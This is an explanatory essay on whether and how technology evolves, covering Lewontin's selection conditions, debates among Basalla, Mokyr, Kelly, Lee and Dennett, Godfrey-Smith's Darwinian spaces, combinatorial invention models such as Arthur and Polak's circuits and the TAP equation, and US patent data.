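# Technology as an evolutionary process beyond human control

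## What it means to say that technology evolves

Technological evolution is change in technologies through variation, copying and differential survival. A toolmaker alters a hammer slightly, other makers copy the altered hammer or ignore it, and after many rounds the hammers in use differ from those of an earlier generation. Historians, economists and anthropologists have used this idea to explain how tools and techniques change. Some writers go further and hold that the process has no end point and that nobody steers it, so technology would keep developing whatever people wanted.

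The word "evolves" can express either the modest idea or the ambitious one, so people can easily move from the first to the second without noticing. Distinguishing the two requires defining some terms, starting with "technology."

### Technology and cultural evolution

Technology includes artefacts (hammers, kayaks, telephones), the designs that artefacts of one type share, and know-how, the knowledge of how to get something done. Theorists disagree about which of these evolves. *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (Brey, 2008) compares three theories. The historian George Basalla holds that artefacts evolve, with a type of artefact corresponding to a species and a single hammer to a member of it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr holds that techniques evolve, and he treats these as sets of instructions. He argues that a new way of washing hands or navigating by the stars may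 need no new object, and that many objects mean nothing to a person who lacks the instructions. The anthropologist Robert Aunger describes two lines of inheritance, one of artefacts and one of ideas in people's heads, each of which alters the other. The choice of theory affects what counts as a copy. If every hammer of some pattern rusts away but the drawings survive in an archive, the line of know-how continues even though the line of artefacts has ended.

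People get most of their know-how from other people, so researchers treat technology as part of cultural evolution. *Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2024) defines this as the idea that cultural change is an evolutionary process, and defines culture as any socially learned information, including skills, beliefs, norms and languages. People inherit genes only from their parents, but they can learn a skill from a teacher, a friend, a book or the internet.

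*Cultural Selection* (Lewens, 2024) borrows an illustration from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the field. A stranger on an Arctic beach with driftwood and seal skins would probably fail to build a kayak. An Inuit builder would have a better chance, because earlier builders taught a method that still earlier ones had improved. Nobody is born knowing how to build a kayak, and no single builder worked out the whole design from nothing.

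### Lewontin's three conditions

Change of this kind counts as evolution by natural selection only if it meets certain conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thought the most commonly cited list was perhaps the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. The members of a population differ from one another (variation). Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change.

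Hammers are an everyday example. They vary in head weight and handle length, and some have a claw for pulling nails. They inherit these traits because a maker who starts a new batch normally works from an existing pattern. They reproduce at different rates because carpenters buy more of some patterns than of others, and makers produce more of what sells.

The inheritance condition is met only if the trait that made a design succeed passes to its copies. Suppose one hammer pattern outsells the rest only because its shop stands next to the railway station. Makers in other towns can copy the hammer but not the location, so their copies will sell no better than any other hammer, and the early success will have no lasting effect on how hammers look.

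Lewontin stressed how little he was assuming. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for a cultural one. He did not require scarcity, since two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. He did not require organisms either, and described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to replicate RNA molecules outside any living cell. One mutant type resisted a chemical that slows the copying. The ordinary molecules took 4.1 minutes to double in number with the chemical present, and the mutants took 2.0. Both took 1.0 without it. At those rates, after 41 minutes with the chemical, the mutants would have doubled twenty and a half times and the ordinary molecules ten times, so a mixture that began with equal numbers would hold about 1,450 mutants for every ordinary molecule.

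Fitness is the propensity to leave offspring, or copies, in a given environment. The mutant RNA, for example, has an advantage in one mixture and none in the other. Applying the idea to technology requires choosing what to count as fitness. Lewens lists several candidates, among them how readily people copy a technique, how fast an idea spreads through a population, and how many learners a person attracts. He thinks theorists need not declare one of them correct as long as they are explicit about which they mean. The first seems the most natural for tools, so a design's fitness is how readily people or machines copy it in given circumstances, compared with its rivals.

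A technology can be fitter in this sense without being better. A cheap hammer that breaks every year may be copied more often than one that lasts a lifetime, even though the carpenters who buy it may be worse off.

Lewontin himself later rejected the extension to culture. In 1999 he and Joseph Fracchia denied that culture has any counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection. They also complained that evolutionary schemes leave out power relations and the particular histories of groups, which they considered the main explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) reports that researchers in the field reply by distinguishing stricter from looser evolutionary explanations. The looser kind requires only that tools vary, that later tools resemble earlier ones, and that some types become more common because they suit local demands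 better. Tools need not copy themselves as genes do. These conditions are close to the ones Lewontin set in 1970. They answer the complaint about power less well, since the "local demands" may be those of whoever is in charge.

### Descent, selection and steering

A person who says that technology evolves may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Descent: technologies come from earlier technologies, with modification.
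- Selection: selection explains which technologies persist better than anyone's intentions do.
- No steering: nobody can steer the overall course of technology.

Descent is the easiest to accept, and the kayak is a fair example of it. But Lewens insists that step-by-step modification of earlier things is a pattern, which is different from its cause. Selection could produce that pattern, and so could reasoning by people who have studied their predecessors' work. He takes an example from *The Descent of Man*, where Darwin explained how rules of good conduct improved gradually, each improvement resting on the last. Darwin appealed to natural selection for the early stages, but to language, collective experience and reason for the later ones, without trying to bring selection in.

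The selection claim is ambiguous about who does the selecting. Brey points out that designers have considerable control over which variants appear but much less over which ones last. Once a product leaves the factory, sellers, users, regulators and chance events determine whether it survives, so the designer's intention may explain little about survival. But buyers and regulators also have intentions. When people use their own criteria to choose which variants to copy, selection is directed, and both Basalla and Mokyr describe technology this way. Selection is blind when it happens through survival and spread alone, with no one applying a criterion. Aunger believes that blind selection happens even in the designer's mind, where ideas compete unconsciously.

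The directed reading of the claim mostly shifts credit from the inventor to many other people. Aunger's reading is far more radical and depends on a theory of the mind that Brey describes without endorsing.

Descent and selection can both occur under human control, so neither shows that technology is beyond it. Brey imagines a breeder who wants, and gets, a rabbit with a white body, a black head and red eyes. Each litter varies, the young resemble their parents, and the breeder chooses which rabbits mate. This process meets Lewontin's conditions, and the last rabbits descend with modification from the first, yet the breeder decides throughout what the line should become. A firm with a product line is in much the same position, because each model derives from the last and the firm decides which models to continue. Brey adds, correctly, that a breeder never controls all the circumstances, but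 the breeder still has partial control.

Unlike a breeder, who selects across an entire population, nobody selects for technology as a whole. Millions of makers and buyers select by their own criteria, and together they may produce a course that none of them chose. Brey concludes that no party can control the process, but his evidence is mainly that product designers find it hard to predict what will succeed in the market, which only counts against control by designers. Whether governments, or firms acting together, could do better depends on facts about competition and institutions that Lewontin's conditions don't cover.

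### From Butler to Kelly

The idea that technology evolves has been tied to the loss of human control from the start. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press of Christchurch on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared. Writing under the name Cellarius, he traced all machinery back to the lever and presented the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He proposed that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. He granted that machines needed people to feed them, repair them and produce their young, but predicted that people would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, it proved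 that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, since the letter also contemplates "a fertile union between two steam engines". In his account, machines evolve under directed selection, with people doing the selecting. He argues that people will lose control because it is always in their interest to choose a better machine. This argument is about incentives, and it would be just as strong if machines had no ancestry.

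Basalla's *The Evolution of Technology* (1989) supplied the historical case studies. It argues against the belief that a few heroic inventors make revolutions that owe little to the past, and its examples include the waterwheel, the steam engine and the transistor. In Brey's account of the theory, economic, military, social and cultural pressures act on the people who choose among artefacts, and the process resembles animal breeding more than natural selection. Basalla noted other limits to the analogy. Different types of artefact easily combine into new types, for instance, while different species usually do not interbreed. He also did not assume that technological evolution leads to progress. *The Nature of Technology* (2009), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, made combination central, arguing that each new technology is built from existing ones.

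Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the name "technium" to all technologies taken together. In *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, Kelly (2007) proposed it as a seventh kingdom of life, with technologies as its species. He conceded that these species hardly ever go extinct. By his account, some five thousand people in the United States still chip flint arrowheads, and they probably make about a million a year. This poses little difficulty for an evolutionary view, because selection needs only that some types leave more copies than others, and most hunters stopped using flint long ago.

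Kelly makes the larger claim that technology's evolution has a direction. In Kelly and Myers's *What Technology Wants* (2010), the transcript of a talk he gave the day his book of that name came out, he credited the technium with a "slight bit of autonomy". He said it "wants" things as a plant wants light and leans towards it, without awareness. The directions he listed included complexity, diversity and specialisation. In Noahpinion's interview *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, he said he had found critics of technology, including Langdon Winner, convincing on the system's independence, but he disagreed with them about whether it is hostile to people.

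He does not think people are helpless, either. According to a review of the book in American Scientist, he regards the rough order of major inventions as largely fixed but the details of their form as open. Part of his evidence is simultaneous invention, as when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for a telephone patent on the same day in 1876. This is good evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but much weaker evidence that a society determined to do without telephones would have had them anyway.

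AI has revived the question because it weakens the dependence on people that Butler took for granted. An AI system is software, so anyone who has the files can copy it exactly, and AI systems can write code, including code for building and testing their successors. People do all the work of variation and inheritance for a hammer, but a technology that helps to design its next version and make its own copies takes over some of that work. Aunger had already counted computer viruses among the artefacts that replicate. Mesoudi asks whether AI is a third form of evolution, alongside genetic and cultural evolution, but leaves the question open. AI still depends on people, though. OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, pointed out that AI exists only as information in hardware that humans build and maintain. To exist on its own, it would need robots to repair that hardware, recycle its materials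 and mine replacements.

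## How far variation, inheritance and selection apply to technology

Bacteria fit Lewontin's three conditions easily because each bacterium is clearly an individual and the two cells it divides into are its offspring. Technology has no such obvious individuals, so anyone who applies the conditions to it must first decide what to count as an individual, what makes one thing a copy of another, and who or what determines how many copies there are.

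### Units, copies and selectors

The unit of selection in technology could be a single artefact, a design, a component or a firm, and the choice can change whether an innovation counts as a success. Around 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois altered the cornet, a brass instrument like a small trumpet, by moving the bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left. This gave the player a better grip. British makers copied the change almost at once, and it eventually became standard. As a feature, the left-hand bell was a great success, but copying by rivals may have cancelled any sales advantage it gave Courtois's firm. Treating components as the unit raises a further difficulty, because a poor fuel pump multiplies as fast as a good one if both are in cars that sell equally well.

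The choice of traits can also change the history that researchers reconstruct. Veloz, Tëmkin and Gabora (2012), in *A Conceptual Network-Based Approach to Inferring the Cultural Evolutionary History*, compared fifteen Baltic psalteries, plucked string instruments from north-eastern Europe, on 80 physical attributes and 20 symbolic ones. On the physical attributes, the instruments mostly grouped by their makers' language family, and the Latvian and Lithuanian ones had links to Estonian ones. On the symbolic attributes, the Latvian and Lithuanian instruments had links to Slavic ones instead. The researchers suggest that apprentices learned construction from masters who spoke their language, while decoration spread between neighbours.

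An earlier family tree, by Ilya Tëmkin and the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge (2007), had not settled which people's psalteries were closest to the Novgorod finds. When Veloz and colleagues gave symbolism three quarters of the weight, the finds moved from the Baltic group to the Finnic one. This placement fits the large Finnic population of medieval Novgorod, but it depends on a weight that the researchers chose.

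Copying is looser in technology than in genetics. A craftsman who examines a rival's cornet has to work out how to make one, and he may use a different method. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) think that models of cultural selection have achieved a good deal, but partly by ignoring how learners reconstruct what they learn. This need not rule out an evolutionary account of technology. Gray, Greenhill and Ross argue that descent with modification does not require culture to contain memes, Richard Dawkins's name for units of imitation that replicate somewhat as genes do.

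Selection can happen without a person choosing. The French philosopher Alain argued in 1908 that the sea shaped the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copied existing boats, but badly made ones sank after a voyage or two and so were not copied. This selection is blind, although the builders presumably also used their own judgment about which boats were good.

### Lee and Dennett on software

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward Lee extends Alain's reasoning to software. Lee, an engineer who has written software for forty years, calls the belief that every aspect of a technology results from somebody's deliberate decision "digital creationism". He once believed this about his own programs, but now thinks that the languages, libraries and tools made by earlier programmers affect a program more than its programmer's decisions do. Whether the program survives depends at least as much on the culture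 that receives it as on its design. He concludes that programmers are agents of mutation in a Darwinian process, and that people never controlled technology, though they can nudge it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained language and culture in Darwinian terms, but his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* treats software as top-down intelligent design. His model case is a lift controller, for which an engineer anticipates every contingency and specifies every response. He also described the Internet as an intelligently designed descendant of the Arpanet, a network that the Pentagon's research agency funded. Lee's reply, *Top Down Intelligent Design*, accepts the lift controller example but calls it a rather simple program. Lee points out that the agency funded only a few of the Internet's protocols, and that those emerged from many failed experiments. Web pages, search engines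 and YouTube owed little to the agency.

The two men are partly talking about different units, since a protocol has designers but the Internet as a whole does not. The blog post *Dennett on De-Darwinizing of Culture* (2015) similarly argues that people write every song deliberately, but a collective process largely independent of their intentions determines which songs last. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Darwinism and cultural change*, likewise holds that different patterns of explanation become relevant at different "grains" of analysis. Dennett's view was less absolute than the lift example suggests. In a 2015 talk that the post quotes, he said that cultural evolution had become "ever more top-down", which makes design a matter of degree. He added that designers were beginning to let evolutionary processes do some of their work again, for instance through genetic algorithms, which vary and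 select candidate solutions.

Lee also concedes some human control when he describes a "facilitated evolution" in which the programmer does part design and part husbandry. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that people never had any control, because husbandry is directed selection and a breeder has at least partial control. His example of predation among programs has the same weakness. Competing browsers died out after Microsoft built its own, Internet Explorer, into Windows free of charge, but Microsoft did this deliberately to eliminate them. Lee is more convincing when he says that nobody designed the whole. He also claims that tools matter more than programmers' decisions, but this is an engineer's judgement that he does not support with any measurement.

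### Darwinian spaces

If design and evolution mix, it would help to have a way of describing the mixture. Peter Godfrey-Smith supplied part of one in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Instead of asking whether a population meets Lewontin's conditions, he asks how far it has each of several properties, and he treats each property as an axis of a space. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five:

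- Fidelity of heredity (H): how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- Abundance of variation (V): how much the members of the population differ.
- Competitive interaction (α): how far one member's reproduction comes at the expense of another's.
- Continuity (C): how smoothly fitness changes with traits. Where C is high, a small change in a trait makes a small difference to fitness.
- Dependence on intrinsic character (S): how far differences in reproduction come from the members' own traits, and not from outside events such as a lightning strike.

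A population with high values of H, S and C is a paradigm case, able to evolve new and useful structures. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of the book of the same name, explains what goes wrong when these values are very low. If H, the fidelity of inheritance, is very low, copying errors destroy adaptations faster than they can accumulate. If S, the degree to which reproductive success depends on intrinsic traits, is very low, reproduction is close to random. If C, the degree to which small changes in traits produce only small changes in fitness, is very low, a population gets stuck on a poor arrangement because no series of small improvements leads away from it.

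Lewontin's two strains of bacteria had a low α, meaning they barely competed, because they had more broth than they could use, yet they still underwent selection. The cells of a human body have a low S, meaning their reproductive success depends little on their own traits, because a cell can have descendants in the next generation only if it belongs to the line that produces eggs and sperm. The fuel pump is similar, since how many are made depends on the car.

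Godfrey-Smith suggested using scores such as high, intermediate and low when these properties are hard to measure. The scores in this table are rough judgements of that kind.

| Population | H | V | α | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in a flask | High | High | High once food runs short | High | High |
| A pedigree dog breed | High | Low | High | High | High |
| A bridge design | Intermediate | Low | Intermediate | Low | Intermediate |
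| An open-source program | High | High | Intermediate | Uneven | Intermediate |

Purebred dogs score low on variation because breeders mate them only within the breed. They score high on S because breeders select them for their own coats, heads and temperaments. Engineers who reuse a bridge design must adapt it to each site, which lowers fidelity. They also build few bridges, which limits variation. A small change in a bridge's proportions can also make a sound structure dangerous.

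Anyone may copy and alter the code of open-source software. The copies are exact and there are many variants, so it resembles bacteria in inheritance and variation. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but the copies compete for users and maintainers. Much of a program's success depends on things outside it, such as how many other programs already rely on it.

The dog breed scores close to the bacteria on Godfrey-Smith's five axes, even though a breeder decides which dogs have puppies. None of the axes measures foresight or shows who does the selecting, and Godfrey-Smith called his list "obviously incomplete". High scores therefore don't show whether people control the process.

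Critics have also doubted whether a single score can capture what matters. O'Connor imagines two populations, one in which the relation between traits and fitness is moderately smooth throughout, and another in which it is flat in one half and rugged in the other. An average would give both the same C, though they would evolve differently. Software resembles the second population, because rewriting every comment in a program has no effect on how it runs, while one misplaced character in the code can stop it. It can also be hard to count individuals. O'Connor cites groves of quaking aspen, where many trunks grow from one root system and may be a single individual. It is similarly unclear whether a million downloads of the same software release should count as one individual or a million.

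A broader complaint is that a theory with so many adjustable settings may explain too little. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of Dennett's book, finds that he lets nearly every interesting parameter of natural selection vary, which can make the theory's empirical content hard to pin down. In *Hanging On To The Edges*, Nettle (2017) argues that cultural cases resemble genetic evolution to such different degrees that there is much less hope of a single Darwinian theory of culture. The difference between the bridge and the program in the table gives his argument some support, and suggests that "technology evolves" is more informative about some technologies than about others.

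### Foresight

Inventors can picture a result before they build it. Möller, Speck and colleagues (2025), in *Transition Processes in Technological Systems*, count this among the main differences from biology, because engineers work towards a purpose set at the start, while biological evolution proceeds by trial and error.

Lewontin's three conditions can hold wherever variants come from, so foresight violates none of them. But foresight weakens the claim that selection explains more than people's intentions do. Suppose one in ten thousand random changes improves a pump, compared with one in ten of an engineer's proposals. With random changes, the elimination of failures explains nearly all of why the surviving pump works, whereas the engineer's knowledge explains most of why the engineer's pump does. This reduction in how much selection explains is a more serious consequence of foresight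 than the faster pace of change.

The size of that loss varies. The lift controller needed little trial and error, while according to Lee the Internet's protocols needed a lot. On Aunger's view of the mind, foresight would also work by blind selection.

Foresight also lets engineers reach designs that organisms could not evolve, because every ancestor of a living thing had to function well enough to reproduce. Möller and colleagues quote the zoologist G. Osche, who told students that nature cannot put up a sign saying "closed for reconstruction". A firm can close a factory, scrap a design and start again. This matters most where C is low, as with bridges, because engineers can calculate their way to a design that small improvements would never reach.

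The paper's example of such a break is digital technology, which it says did not evolve directly from analogue predecessors. This claim is more convincing for the working principle than for the components. Early digital computers used relays and vacuum tubes that telephone and radio engineers already had, so their components were still inherited from earlier technology.

### Borrowing and revival

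As Basalla noted, types of artefact combine more easily than species do, and this makes their ancestry hard to trace. Eldredge, who collects cornets, tried to fit them into a family tree. According to the blog post *Cornets* (2013), an early version covered 36 instruments and 17 traits. It looked more like a bush, with the same features appearing in many lineages in quick bursts. He concluded that most methods biologists use to reconstruct ancestry do not suit manufactured objects.

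In their 2007 paper, Tëmkin and Eldredge replaced the tree with a network of 39 cornets, in which extra branches connect separate lineages. They analysed the same data in three ways, producing two trees and a network. They then drew the network's cross-links onto one of the trees and kept only those supported by at least one trait in the other analysis. *Cornets* doubts that anyone else could repeat this procedure, although the data are available, so the individual links deserve caution. Borrowing itself is hardly in doubt, because after the left-hand bell appeared, makers began fitting it to cheaper cornets from an older lineage, which still had an earlier type of valve.

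Borrowing between types of artefact weakens the comparison between those types and species, and it means that a single tree misrepresents their history. Variation, inheritance and selection still apply, provided that features count as units as well as whole instruments. Borrowing mostly speeds up the process, since a good idea needs to be invented only once. Gray and colleagues note that biological evolution, like cultural evolution, is often far from tree-like, and bacteria take up genes from distant relatives.

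*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that anyone can define "Darwinian" broadly enough to include culture, and asks whether doing so is useful. In living things, ancestry runs in one direction and its pattern is stable, but researchers studying cornets have to establish how features spread before they can say much about selection.

Abandoned designs can also come back. The "shepherd's crook" cornet, named after a deep bend in its tubing, dominated the later nineteenth century and nearly disappeared around 1900. Old horns, catalogues and patent drawings have since allowed makers to revive it. The passenger pigeon, whose last known member died in 1914, could not return in this way. But the cornet's revival is a puzzle only if artefacts are what evolves, since the line of know-how never ended. Revival is consistent with the claim that technology evolves,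 and it can speed up later change because makers need not rediscover what they once knew. Möller and colleagues recommend keeping older versions in reserve.

Counting the designs that appear and disappear avoids some of the problems with ancestry. In *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016) observed that few people had tried to quantify technological diversity systematically. They attribute changes in the diversity of American cars to competition and extinction. This kind of result supports the view that rival technologies affect one another's survival, as rival species do. But it cannot distinguish blind from directed selection, because a car model usually goes extinct when managers decide to stop making it.

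### Simultaneous invention

People working independently have made many of the same inventions and discoveries, which suggests that invention doesn't depend mainly on exceptional individuals. "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 examples, including the calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace each proposed.

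The list is strong evidence that many inventions, like Bell's telephone, might well have come from someone else once the ingredients existed and enough people were working on the problem. Biology has a parallel in convergence. Möller and colleagues give the example of succulents, water-storing plants that evolved in several unrelated lineages under similar dry conditions. But inventors in the same decade are much less independent than those plants, because they often share textbooks, instruments and the prospect of a patent.

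The list cannot show that inventions in general are inevitable, because it contains only successes. Suppose that 1,000 inventions are possible and that 1,000 inventors each hit on one at random. On average, about 264 of the inventions would have two or more inventors, 368 would have exactly one, and 368 would have none. Someone in that world could compile a longer list than Ogburn and Thomas did, even though more than a third of the possible inventions had not been made. Real inventors crowd around problems that others also care about, which would produce more duplicates on those problems and more neglect elsewhere than random choice would.

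Whether two inventions count as the same also depends on how specifically one describes them. In the nineteenth century, several kinds of valve gave brass instruments a full chromatic scale. Makers in France and England settled on pistons, while those in German-speaking countries, Russia and Italy kept rotary valves, and both kinds still work well. Some kind of valve may have been close to inevitable once metalworkers could make one, but neither the piston nor the rotary design was.

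Adoption is a separate matter from invention, as it was with the telephone, because every duplicate invention on the list came from people who already wanted to solve the problem. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, but archaeologists have found no sign that they used carts. The usual explanation is that they had no draught animals.

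## Open-ended invention and the growing number of possible technologies

Ancient Mexico had wheels but no carts, which suggests that what a society can invent next depends on what it already has. Each addition may make further inventions possible. Writers who think technology has no end point usually rely on this idea.

An open-ended process keeps producing new kinds of things without settling into a final state. Improving a hammer for one size of nail is not open-ended, because eventually no change makes it better. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) sets a stricter standard for technology as a whole, requiring that technologies keep becoming more diverse and more complex and that the range of problems they solve keep growing.

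The record so far fits this description. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, estimate that toolmakers 2.6 million years ago had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool. People living between 50,000 and 15,000 years ago had perhaps several hundred, Mesopotamians 5,000 years ago had perhaps thousands of tools of all kinds, and people today have billions. These figures are rough, and the last is probably based on much finer distinctions between products than the first, but the number has clearly grown. Past growth cannot show that invention will never stop, so the claim that technology has no end point needs an explanation of why invention would continue.

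### Invention by combination

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term "adjacent possible" for everything that can arise in one step from what already exists. For example, about 300,000 years ago, people began fastening stone blades to bone handles with sinew. The hafted knife entered the adjacent possible when people had blades, handles and sinew. Once someone made one, anything that required only a hafted knife and other existing things entered it too.

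Steel and colleagues also use the term more loosely, writing that the Space Shuttle was already in the adjacent possible when Robert Goddard was trying to invent rocketry in the early twentieth century. The one-step definition excludes the Shuttle, because it also needed computers that nobody had built yet. The stricter use is preferable because the looser one counts almost anything people eventually build as having been adjacent all along.

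W. Brian Arthur's combination theory explains how people move into the adjacent possible. *An -ology of technology*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists three principles: new technologies are combinations of existing ones, each component is itself a small technology, and every technology exploits some natural effect. Radio shows how these combinations build on one another. According to *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004), engineers in 1912 combined the triode vacuum tube with other standard parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates a pure wave, and then the mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. With these, engineers could build continuous-wave transmitters and receivers, and broadcasting followed.

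In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) argues that new building blocks come from combining old ones and from capturing newly discovered phenomena. Discovery is needed because somebody first had to find the effects that the parts exploit. Arthur calls both sources "not at all Darwinian". This is true of where the variants come from, since animals do not evolve by assembling organs from other species. But somebody or something still has to determine which combinations last, so Arthur's theory is best understood as an account of variation that leaves room for selection.

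### The evolving circuits

Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tried out the theory in a simulation whose technologies were logic circuits, which turn one set of 0s and 1s into another. Most runs began with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. The researchers also listed needs, such as comparing or adding two numbers. At each step the program wired between two and twelve existing circuits together at random and checked the result against the list. It kept a new circuit that came closer to meeting a need than the best existing one, or did the same job at lower cost. Every circuit it kept became a component for later circuits.

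Given a list of needs aimed at addition, the program produced an 8-bit adder, which adds two numbers of up to 255 each, within 64,000 steps. Random wiring alone would have had almost no chance of finding it, because the number of possible functions with that many inputs and outputs has more than 177,000 digits.

The program succeeded because it could reuse simpler circuits it had already found and kept. One of these was the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry. When the researchers removed the full adder from the list of needs but left the larger adders on it, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

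With a broader list of needs, the program built a wider range of circuits but took longer to reach any particular complex one, and some runs needed more than 675,000 steps to find a 4-bit adder. The program also did worse when the researchers replaced the intermediate needs with arbitrary functions of the same size. Addition suits this method because a large adder repeats the pattern of a small one. The experiment can't show whether most human problems have a similar structure, which remains an open question.

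The experiment is good evidence that a process with no foresight can reach complicated designs through useful intermediate ones, but weak evidence that invention never ends, because Arthur and Polak wrote a finite list of needs. Once the program had met every need on the list with the fewest possible components, no further circuit would have counted as an improvement, so an open-ended process also requires new needs.

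### The equation of the adjacent possible

Kauffman and several collaborators turned the theory into an equation. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, whose title abbreviates "theory of the adjacent possible", study several versions. With some letters changed, the main one is:

M(t+1) = (1 − m) × M(t) + Σ aᵢ × C(M(t), i)

The symbols have these meanings:

- M(t) is the number of distinct items, such as kinds of tool, at step t, and M(t+1) is the number one step later.
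- m is the fraction of items that disappear at each step, so (1 − m) × M(t) is what remains of the old stock.
- i is the number of items that go into a combination.
- C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i items from the M(t) available. Four items, for example, give six pairs.
- aᵢ is the fraction of combinations of i items that yield something new. It usually falls as i rises, because joining ten things is harder than joining two.
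- Σ means adding up the results for every i from 2 to M(t).

If every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, two items become 3, then 7, then 127, and at the fourth step a number with 39 digits. Part of this growth comes from the equation counting the same combinations again at each step. When Cortês and colleagues corrected for the repetition in this simple case, growth was still almost as explosive, with the sequence running 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 600,000 trillion.

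The mechanism is easier to follow when only pairs can combine. M items make M(M − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to M²/2 when M is large. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, treat time as continuous, so that growth happens smoothly and not in steps. In that form, with a for the rate at which each pair yields something new and m for the rate of loss, the pairs-only equation is:

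dM/dt = aM²/2 − mM

The left side is the speed at which the stock grows. Suppose a is 0.001, m is zero and the stock starts at 100. Then M = 1/(0.01 − 0.0005t), which gives 200 items at time 10, 400 at time 15 and 800 at time 17.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the stock becomes infinite at time 20.

Losses can prevent this if the starting stock is small enough. If m is 0.1, gains and losses balance at 2m/a, or 200 items. A stock of 100 gains 5 items per unit of time and loses 10, so it shrinks, and it keeps shrinking because fewer items make fewer pairs. A stock of 300 gains 45 and loses 30, so it grows, and it becomes infinite at about time 11.

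Real growth cannot diverge, because people, materials and working hours are finite and every invention takes some time. The infinity comes from treating time as continuous. If the model again starts from 100 items without losses, but adds new items once per unit of time, it reaches about 955 items at time 20 and remains finite at every later step. Bellina and colleagues therefore warn against using such a curve to predict the date of a great transformation. In a well-known 1960 paper, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead began to slow around 1970. The fitted date also depends heavily on when the data stop. By the 1960 paper's calculation, Charlemagne would have predicted an infinite population 300 years after his own time, and Napoleon only 30 years after his.

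### Was the Industrial Revolution inevitable?

In the most ambitious use of the equation, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, try to explain why incomes changed little for most of human history and then rose steeply from the nineteenth century. Their model tracks the number of kinds of goods as people modify a single good or combine up to four, as when gliders and internal combustion engines were combined to make the aeroplane. It produces a very long flat stretch and then a sudden takeoff, with no change in the underlying process. They conclude that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause such as Protestantism or English institutions, because people who tinker, talk and trade would have had one sooner or later.

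Koppl and colleagues consider what they call "grabbing", the seizure of other people's goods. In a story by the Roman writer Petronius, a craftsman shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor has him killed to protect the value of gold. They accept that grabbing lowers the chance of successful invention, but argue that even a very low chance eventually produces takeoff.

Takeoff can take a long time to arrive. In one of Cortês and colleagues' calculations, cutting the success rate to a hundredth lengthened the wait from 85 steps to 7,800. An institution that delays takeoff that much is a large part of any explanation of when and where it happened. Koppl and colleagues also model only net additions to the stock of goods, so the stock can never fall. Steel and colleagues, in a paper that shares an author, Kauffman, with Koppl's, added random losses and ran a simulation ten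 times, starting with ten items. The stock exploded in seven runs and died out in three. With losses included, the takeoff that Koppl and colleagues rely on is no longer guaranteed.

The model's fit to the history of world output is not strong support either. The model has nine adjustable values, and the researchers took population from historical estimates rather than deriving it. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary growth model would give a similar curve if its rate of innovation rose over a century or two, for instance because of mass production and better transport. They reply that those changes came from combining earlier ideas. This is reasonable, but it means that the shape of the curve can't be used to choose between the explanations.

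### Combinations in American patents

Patents allow a more direct test of whether inventors combine existing technologies. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that account for what is new in it. One code, for instance, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) examined the codes on patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77 per cent had at least two. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code, but by the end of the period only about 12 per cent did.

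New codes appeared much more slowly after about 1870, while the numbers of patents and new combinations of codes kept growing together. About 60 per cent of new patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used, and the rest reused an existing one. This ratio stayed roughly constant for nearly two centuries.

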